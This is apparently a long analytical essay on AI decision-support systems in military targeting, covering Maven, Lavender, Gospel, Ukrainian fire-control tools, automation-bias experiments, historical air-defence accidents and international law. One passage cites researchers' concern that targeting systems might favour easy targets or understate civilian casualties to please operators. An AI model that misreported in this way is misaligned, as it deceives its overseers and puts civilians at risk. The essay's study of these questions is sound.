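The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed bad intelligence and outdated images, but they added that people had trusted Maven too much. Some users apparently expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is not clear why. If they did, Maven may have made an old kind of mistake more likely by giving people a reason to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

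CNN's sources said instead that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in one program and the misplaced trust was in another. The remedies would differ, because better software would help people who wrongly believed that a check existed but would do little about superiors who had decided to ignore the warnings.

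The fixes so far have mostly been to software. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong entry remains until a person changes it. The military also says it has strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike, which may matter more than the software changes.

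The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, lawmakers say, and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had still not published it by October 23. The UN mission, which examined the conduct of the United States as a whole, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had breached the duty of precautions by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence."

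David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and the published accounts don't contradict him. The dispute is about what that person knew and had time to check. Whether such an approval counts as a decision is a separate question.

### Israel: Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The military had mislabelled a building in Minab. The debate over AI in Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, is mainly about software that labelled people.

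Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, is the less disputed of Israel's systems because the military itself has publicised how fast it works. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day, about half of which the military attacked. The new rate of target production is 730 times the old one. In early November 2023, about a month into the war, the military said it had identified more than 12,000 targets.

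The rise was so steep that either Gaza had always contained thousands of military sites that analysts were too slow to find, or the standard for calling something a target had changed, or both. Kochavi's figures are not enough to tell which.

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to score each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It learned from data on known militants to look for features such as changing phones often or being in a chat group with a militant. Nadibaidze and colleagues recount that the US National Security Agency had tried something similar in Pakistan with a program called Skynet, which scored people by their phone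 records to find couriers for terrorist groups.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had approved the system's wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90 percent of them correct.

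If those numbers are right, one officer could have reviewed the list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of 10 percent across the list would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Both results are only illustrations, because nobody outside the military knows how many of the 37,000 went through such a review or how many the army attacked.

The 10 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. The officers who checked the sample presumably compared Lavender's output with other Israeli intelligence, so they could have missed mistakes common to both. The result also depends on who counts as a militant. A police officer or a man who left Hamas years ago might count under a loose definition but not a strict one. Accuracy measured at one score threshold is also poor evidence of accuracy among the names that the army added after lowering it.

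"Where's Daddy?" was used at a later stage. It tracked people already marked and alerted officers when those people entered their family homes, where Abraham's sources said they were easier to attack. Their families were likely to be there too, so an attack endangered them even when Lavender's identification of the target was correct. The target might also have left before the bomb fell. Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

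The Israeli military rejected the central claims. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the "system" in question was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently and assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

In December 2024, a Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin described Lavender as software that predicts membership of a militant group, which contradicts the military's denial. It also reported that senior officers had argued over the quality of AI-produced intelligence, and that an internal audit had found that language software misinterpreted Arabic slang. Citing that investigation, Kahn and colleagues conclude that early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They read the use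 of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted.

Kahn and colleagues make this point in a footnote and treat the controversy as outside the scope of their paper, so it should not be taken as a refutation of Abraham's sources. The two accounts are also closer than they first appear, because in both the most consequential decision was where people set the threshold, before any officer saw an individual name. If commanders lower the score at which someone becomes a suspect from 90 to 80, thousands of names may join the list at once, without any change in the software or new evidence about those people. Abraham's officers likewise said that the length of the list depended on where the army set the threshold.

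The military has never accepted that Lavender predicts anything. It is unclear whether 20-second checks were common, limited to certain units, or only the last step in a longer process. No outsider has seen the sample behind the 10 percent figure. All sides agree, however, that software helped to find targets and that officers had to approve the attacks.

### Ukraine: from a sighting to a shell

Ukraine's best-known systems mostly deal with soldiers and vehicles near the front line, and are mainly meant to get information to people who can use it. Delta, which the defence ministry took over from a volunteer group, combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops and civilians on one map. Volunteers also built Kropyva, a tablet program that gives artillery crews maps and calculates how to aim. GIS Arta matches targets with guns, much as a taxi app matches passengers with drivers.

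In a typical attack, a drone pilot might see a Russian howitzer in a line of trees and mark its position. The sighting appears on other units' screens within seconds. The matching software looks for guns that are in range and free to fire, and suggests one. The battery commander accepts, the aiming program works out the angle, and the crew fires while the drone pilot watches where the shell lands.

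In 2022 The Times of London reported that GIS Arta had cut the time from sighting a target to firing on it from 20 minutes to one. A howitzer that moves five minutes after it fires will escape return fire that takes 20 minutes to arrive, but not return fire that takes one. However, the figure comes from people promoting the system, and firing probably takes longer on a normal day, with jammed radios and too few shells, than in the best case.

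Much of this is AI only in a loose sense, since calculating a shell's path is physics and picking the nearest free gun takes a few written rules. Kahn and colleagues group all three with Maven and Lavender as AI decision support because they combine sensor data and produce recommendations. That is a reasonable description of their use, but the risks differ. A program that assigns guns relies on an earlier identification of the target. It can waste shells or direct fire dangerously close to friendly troops, but it will target a civilian van only if a person or a recognition program has already reported the van as military.

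Recognising targets is harder. A Ukrainian drone developer said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that automatic targeting caught fewer than half of targets because the rest were camouflaged. The Ukrainian drone companies Livingstone interviewed said they left the final decision to strike to a person.

### Pace is easier to establish than accuracy

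The evidence that these systems increase speed and scale is fairly strong, even though most of it comes from interested parties, because people with opposite motives agree on it. American officials and Kochavi presented the pace as an achievement, while Abraham's sources and the officials who talked about Minab described it as a danger. Their accounts of procedure are also useful, especially where they explain how a mistake passed from one office to another.

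Vendors' claims need more caution. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI* (2026) reports that retired generals and defence officials helped the company Rhombus sell predictive AI to the American military, but that records show the pitch did not always match reality. Leaks have the opposite bias, because an officer is more likely to call a journalist about a shocking practice than about software that worked and that colleagues checked properly.

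Accuracy is much harder to judge. Livingstone reports that, in Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven's identifications were correct about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Yet Nadibaidze and colleagues note that Frank Whitworth, then director of the agency that manages much of Maven, had said that its models "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The two claims may refer to different models, objects or conditions. Both are at least two years old, and the software has changed since.

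Even a current, honestly reported figure of this kind would not show how many proposed targets are wrong. Suppose a program scans 50 rocket launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks, recognises 60 percent of the launchers and mistakes 5 percent of the trucks for launchers. It will flag 30 launchers and 50 trucks, so five out of eight alerts are false. In a column containing only launchers, the same program would raise no false alarms. The error rate among proposed targets therefore depends on what is in the area searched as well as on the program, so a test on a range in North Carolina may be a poor guide to the error rate on a street in Gaza.

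Another approach is to count civilian deaths, as Shabibi did for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the investigation, reports no evidence that the software reduced harm or made attacks more accurate, which seriously challenges officials who promised both. But it does not establish that Maven caused the rise in deaths, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia nine months earlier, in March 2017. The Pentagon also keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the others.

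The main thing missing from all these wars is a comparison with what would have happened without the software. Without Maven, the Minab school might have stayed off the first day's target list, or an exhausted analyst might have copied the same wrong entry from the same database. Without Lavender, the Israeli army might have attacked fewer people, or it might have bombed as heavily with less information. More careful software could even increase total civilian deaths if each strike became safer but commanders ordered many more of them. For example, halving the deaths per strike while tripling the number of strikes would raise the total by half.

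Military success is no easier to attribute. O'Connor writes that nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." A count of targets hit is therefore a poor measure of what the targeting software contributed, though one inconclusive war does not show that the software failed at its own task.

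Armed forces could answer some of these questions from their own files. A useful record would cover every target the software proposed, how long each reviewer spent on it, what other evidence the reviewer consulted, how often reviewers rejected targets, and what investigators later found on the ground. Without such records, most of the direct evidence on how well people catch a machine's mistakes comes from experiments, where researchers know the right answer.

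## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

People who check a machine's advice may follow it when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). Automation bias takes two forms. An officer makes an error of commission by approving an attack on a bakery that software has labelled a rocket depot. If the software misses the real depot, the officer makes an error of omission by not looking for it because no alert appeared.

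Algorithm aversion gets less attention but can be just as harmful. An officer who dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school may kill as many people as one who accepts a false report that it is a barracks. Either mistake can look like good judgement at the time, because nobody in the headquarters knows yet whether the machine is right.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only 7 or 10 seconds to look and no clear view of the whole aircraft.

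In most of these rounds, a supposed team member then made a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the team member as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They scripted the advice and made it right or wrong at random, so the results do not depend on any AI model's abilities.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on how much they knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. Those with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. On this view, people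 with no background in AI distrust it, those with a modest background trust it too readily, and experts know when to question it.

The curve fits that theory, but it counts switches to right and wrong advice alike, so it shows how readily people changed their minds rather than how often the machine misled them. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested system. The fall at the top of the index depends on relatively few people, since three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was 0.86. The researchers also could not assign anyone a background in AI, so other differences between participants may explain part of the curve.

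### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, offered a tiny amount of course credit, and received 236 completed surveys. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

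Participants identified the aircraft by checking the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail against a guide. In the five harder rounds out of ten, the picture hid one of these features completely, so nobody could verify the advice. The researchers therefore looked for errors only in the easier rounds where the advice came from the AI.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
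| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted estimate of following wrong advice, in trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates are higher mainly because they leave out the trials in which the advice was right, where nobody could have followed wrong advice. Those were about half of the trials, so leaving them out roughly doubles the rates. The adjusted analysis also allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The margins of error, from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, do not overlap.

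The figure of about 45 percent for rejecting right advice is harder to interpret because it seems to include everyone who received right advice and kept their first answer, even if that answer was already right. The cadets received right advice in roughly 258 of their 516 trials, and the researchers count 229 rejections, or nearly nine in ten. The cadets had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right without help, so in most of these cases they probably agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The measure therefore only weakly supports their conclusion that aversion was much more common than bias.

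The 8.3 percent figure understates how many of the machine's mistakes got past the cadets, because it counts only those who switched to a wrong answer and leaves out those who had already made the same mistake. Suppose the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice. Out of 100 wrong recommendations, the cadet would already be wrong in 23 cases and would switch from a right answer in another 8, so about 31 mistakes would get through. For the civilians, who got 52 percent right in practice, the same calculation gives 48 already wrong and 18 who switch, or 66 in total.

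These totals are rough, and they may be too low because the practice rounds had no time limit. But they suggest that when the cadets missed a mistake, it was usually because they found the task difficult, not because they deferred to the machine. They also suggest that the cadets did better than the civilians mostly because they were better at the task. Armies may improve their reviewers more by teaching them to recognise aircraft than by warning them about AI.

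The cadets were students, and comparing three features with a guide is much simpler than working out what a warehouse is for. The test could not detect errors of omission, because participants could not revise their answers in rounds without advice. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues rightly reply that identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of AI, but young people in general may have become more wary of AI over those three years.

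The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped. But people choose to apply to West Point and the academy selects among them, so cadets may have differed from other students before they arrived. In the adjusted analysis, a stronger background in AI did not predict who would resist wrong advice.

Two features of the test probably made it easier than real work. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a target nomination usually sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong half the time, which no army would accept in a real tool, and people can become less careful when a tool is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate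 systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

### Soldiers who distrust the software

An Israeli experiment came closer to real targeting and found the opposite problem. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, researchers built a replica of targeting software in military use. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

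In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky describes a study run with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

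This finding seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the screen shows. However, approving fewer strikes is a mistake only if the software deserved as much confidence as the officers did. Similarly, a detailed explanation that leads people to approve more strikes does not necessarily help them approve the right ones. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce the hundredth nomination of a night shift, so the result does not settle how officers behaved at the pace reported from Gaza and Iran.

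The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* studied how participants acted in realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force. It concluded that people working with an AI decision support system may give its data no weight at all.

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied what makes officers trust AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed, and who regulated it, so that he could estimate the effect of each separately.

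On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise technology to 0.70 for the most precise. Trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, but 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest. Both American and international regulation raised trust, while adoption by China or Russia made no clear difference.

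These answers are sensible, but the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* explains that they come from a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers. Lushenko presents them as evidence about strategic decisions, although the scenario asked about army forces using a new technology in war. The officers also rated written descriptions and never had to find an error, so their answers don't show whether those who insist on human supervision would supervise well.

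In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 trainee officers at universities across the United States. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets look more cautious, but the two studies measured different things, and a cadet could accept an imperfect system in principle and still notice when it mislabels an aircraft.

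### Two accidents in air defence

The American Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed its two crew. A little over a week later, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified the friendly aircraft as attacking missiles. The Patriot crews could not see the aircraft themselves. The control station displays the computers' output as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

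The Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted at least eight of these engagements as successes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

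The Patriot operators were doing what the Army had taught them, although the shootdowns look like errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias in an individual from procedures that call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. The Patriot case fits the second description at least as well as the first. A sceptical crew would also have had little to check the screen against. The coded signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had performed very poorly, and a battery could be "very much alone," in the board's words, because its links to other air-defence systems were so weak.

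On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification in favour of their own, which was wrong.

The official inquiry does not support the claim that the crew rejected a correct identification from the Aegis system. In a review included in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Aegis sensors had collected accurate data, but that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. That was the crew's job, so they had no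 correct identification from the system to reject.

The crew first labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile." Then one of them picked up a military identification signal and announced that the plane was an F-14 fighter. The airliner was not sending that signal, which may have come from another aircraft because the operator had pointed the equipment at the area around an airport that the military also used. To follow a plane after take-off, the operator had to move the setting by hand.

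The mistake about altitude comes closest to algorithm aversion. The plane was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet when the captain fired, but a crew member reported that it was descending, as if to attack. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than five minutes to decide about the plane. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which suggests that the crew had to work this out from changing numbers.

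The crew therefore misread accurate data rather than overruling good advice. They also believed an identification signal that probably belonged to another plane, which is closer to automation bias. Crowe thought neither mistake was decisive, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified plane as a threat anyway. But Crowe was defending the crew, and his first public account had been wrong. He had said the plane was diving outside its normal air corridor, but investigators found it was climbing inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

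### Which remedies work?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that training, design and better procedures can all reduce automation bias. Their evidence is three case studies, of Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and American air defence. Case studies can show how such errors arise, but not how many a training course would prevent. To measure that, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of a group of officers and then test the whole group. None of the military experiments described here used this design, so the West Point result is encouraging but does not establish that training works.

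There is better evidence on the effect of telling people how far to trust a system, because Horowitz and Kahn assigned the descriptions at random. Among their 9,000 participants, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice, human or AI, was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it could not make the cadets more accurate. An honest description can also fail to improve accuracy if the system was tested in conditions different from those in which it is used.

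Explanations have had mixed effects. More detail made the Israeli participants as willing to act on the software's information as on an officer's. According to the abstract, it also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

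They also report from that review that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The accidents suggest the same, though neither tested such a design. The Patriot operators needed a working identification signal or a view from another radar. The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control, but that would have been little help to a crew with no other source of information.

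On the Vincennes, several people had access to the altitude data. Crowe wanted a senior officer in the control room to confirm important reports, such as a loss of altitude, before the captain acted on them. Three other crew members had supported the claim that the plane was descending, but the investigators could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, their agreement added no evidence. Anyone rechecking the display would also have had little time, because the captain decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

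## When does a recommendation become the decision?

The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide and a false report about the plane's altitude, but he clearly made the decision to fire. When software finds the target, gathers the evidence and suggests which bomb to use, and an officer with hundreds more cases waiting clicks "approve", it is harder to say who made the decision.

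On the formal view, a recommendation becomes a decision when a person with the authority to refuse a strike approves it, and the machine has only advised. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, drew a similar line for the military news site Task & Purpose. He considers the critical distinction to be between AI "supporting" the kill chain, an informal name for the steps that lead to an attack, and AI "controlling" it. The formal view is easy to apply because anyone with access to the log can see who approved a strike and when. It also means the officer who approved the strike can't blame the software.

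On the functional view, approval counts as a decision only if the person had time to consider the case, information that did not come from the software that made the recommendation, an understanding of what that software can and cannot do, and real freedom to refuse. For the grain warehouse, that might mean twenty minutes with the file, an informant's report that the program never processed, the knowledge that the program recognises trucks but not rocket motors, and a superior who accepts a refusal. These conditions depend on each other, since extra time is of little use to an officer who can see only the program's own summary.

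The functional view underlies meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must have enough information, time and power to decide on the use of force. The standard grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also applies it to decision support. The organisation wants states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within the "cognitive capacities of users", and to prevent anyone from automating life-and-death decisions that a person then approves only on paper. States have not agreed how much time or how many sources the standard requires, so two governments could both endorse it and run very different operations.

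A commander could fairly object that nobody has ever met these conditions in full. Long before AI, commanders approved targets from a line on a list and trusted the analysts who wrote it. If relying on other people's work means that someone else made the decision, commanders have rarely made targeting decisions. The best reply is to apply the conditions to the chain of people as a whole, not just to the last person. A commander who spends thirty seconds on a target that three analysts have studied for a week is relying on human judgement. But if the analysts also spent thirty seconds each because they assumed the software had checked everything, the commander is relying on very little human judgement.

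### When advice works like a weapon

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two kinds of system for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Their main points are these:

| | Autonomous weapon | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | The attack | Potentially every stage |
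| Role | Carries out a decision that people made beforehand in general terms | Informs a person who decides about a particular target |
| How a false identification leads to harm | Directly, unless something stops the attack | Only if a person believes it and acts on it |
| When people make the legal judgement | Before they activate the weapon | While they are using the software's output |
| Main concern | Users may be unable to foresee or control its effects | Users may rely on it too much |
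| Typical safeguards | Limits on targets, area and duration; a way to stop it | Users' ability to challenge, correct or ignore the output |

The same equipment can serve as a decision support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on its setting. In the Patriot's manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at the target that the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision support system can also become a "de facto" autonomous weapon without any change of setting, if speed and automation bias reduce the operator to passive approval.

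They name three things that make a recommendation more or less likely to become the decision. One is the setting, such as how many civilians are nearby and how fast the scene changes. Another is what the software connects to, since some experimental programs can aim a weapon automatically for the operator. The third is the rules about who may authorise what, and with how much automation. In their example, Israel's Gospel system, people keep the formal authority to strike but reportedly work so fast that little stands between a recommendation and an attack.

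Calling such a system a weapon goes slightly too far, because a pilot may still notice a school bus and the headquarters can slow down tomorrow without changing any equipment.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the assumption that decision support is harmless because it only assists. They examine Israel's reported use of such software since October 2023 and argue that it has become part of the core tasks of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. In their view, this can limit people's role in legally important decisions or even exclude them. The case study depends on reports that the Israeli military disputes, but the argument applies to any army that uses software for those tasks. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, adds that people often treat software errors as minor because they expect someone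 to correct them later. The errors go uncorrected if the reviewer expects the software to be right.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways argue that the software structures a decision before any person is involved. In their example, analysts ask for targets and receive a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to attack it, and the system matches aircraft with bombs. The analyst chooses freely at both steps, but only from what the system has offered.

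Some faults would be hard to see from the approval screen. A system might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm but of little value, or understate civilian casualties because operators prefer low figures. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that researchers have observed the underlying faults in experiments with frontier AI models, and that similar faults could plausibly affect military systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not name the models or document a case in war. Human staff also leave things off lists and flatter their superiors, but a commander can question them separately and may find that they disagree with each other.

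### How a longer list changes the review

Suppose five reviewers each spend ten hours checking a targeting tool's nominations, 10 percent of which are wrong. Together they have 3,000 minutes.

| Illustrative figures | 1,000 nominations | 10,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time for each case | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 500 |

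Ten times as many nominations lead to 25 times as many wrong approvals, because hastier review makes each nomination 2.5 times as likely to be wrongly approved. The two cases are the same on the formal view, because a person approved every target in both.

If the reviewers also approve every correct nomination, the share of approved targets that are wrong rises from about 2 percent (20 of 920) to about 5 percent (500 of 9,500), while the number of wrong targets rises 25-fold. A headquarters that reported only the share might not notice how many more people it was putting in danger.

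Adding 45 reviewers would restore the three minutes, but a team of 50 that caught 80 percent of the errors would still let 200 wrong targets through. To get back to 20, the team would have to catch 98 percent. The original five, still catching half of the errors, would also let 20 through if the tool's error rate fell from 10 percent to 0.4 percent.

The fall from 80 to 50 percent is an assumption. It would be smaller if most mistakes were obvious at a glance, such as marking a hospital with a red cross on its roof as a target, and larger if spotting a mistake meant opening a second file, which hardly anyone can do in 18 seconds.

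Real operations have come near these volumes. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets within 96 hours early in recent operations, and that Grok, xAI's language model, generated 2,000 of them. It is unclear whether "generated" means Grok found the sites or ranked sites analysts already knew about. At that pace, the imaginary team of five would have 2.4 minutes for each target. The actual force had far more people, and staff had prepared some of the targets in advance. But Woodcock and Dorsey also mention a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which would produce the table's 10,000 nominations in one ten-hour shift.

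### What must a reasonable commander verify?

The law of war sets no minimum time for reviewing a target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, requires attackers to take precautions, including verifying the target as far as feasible. Lawyers judge a commander's assessment against what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions with the same information. A commander can therefore approve an attack that turns out to be a terrible mistake without breaking the law, as long as the checks beforehand were reasonable.

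What counts as a reasonable check should depend on how the software tends to fail. If it ranks entries from an old database, somebody needs to check the date of the latest image, and if it recognises vehicles, somebody needs to find out who is inside. A confidence score cannot replace either check, because it does not reflect information the software never processed.

Commanders must also act on risks they knew or should have known about. Woodcock and Dorsey apply this duty to the school in Minab, using a former US Defense Intelligence Agency analyst's testimony in a Sky documentary. The analyst said that colleagues routinely warned senior staff about facility records that had gone years without review, although internal rules required developed targets to be rechecked every three to five years. According to the analyst, leaders considered this level of maintenance acceptable. Woodcock and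 Dorsey conclude that commanders should have known of the risk.

That conclusion applies more strongly to the institution than to any one officer. A warning inside an intelligence agency may never reach the commander who approves a strike, and the account comes from one former employee. But if an organisation knows its records are out of date and then buys software to act on them faster, the problem is foreseeable, whoever gives the final approval.

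The law accepts that time pressure can limit which checks are feasible, as when a rocket launcher is about to fire and there are only minutes to check. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. A military planner would answer that speed is sometimes essential, because an enemy who survives the first day can hide and shoot back. Human Rights Watch's rule is easiest to defend for buildings that have stood for years, since staff can check those before the war starts.

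Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that fast operations will gradually change what counts as reasonable. If every modern army approves targets in seconds, a commander who does the same will look normal. They present this as a risk and do not claim that the legal standard has already changed.

### Does decision software need a legal review?

Article 36 of the same protocol requires its member states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Autonomous weapons clearly need this review. It is less certain whether decision support systems do, because the protocol does not define those terms.

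Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that targeting software is a means of warfare, which he defines, as is common, as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" meet this test even if people make the final decisions, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position and would review decision support that sits inside a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, wants these systems to face the same rigour as any weapon.

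The United States has not joined the protocol. Buchan explains that it reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but not means of warfare in general. The review therefore covers American decision software only if it is an integral part of a weapon, as a missile's targeting sensor is. Buchan treats the whole of Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. A tool that sends its output to analysts has no such chain. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such tools either, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support and make legal review mandatory.

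More than 170 states belong to the protocol, but membership does not guarantee a review. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. Those countries usually keep the results secret.

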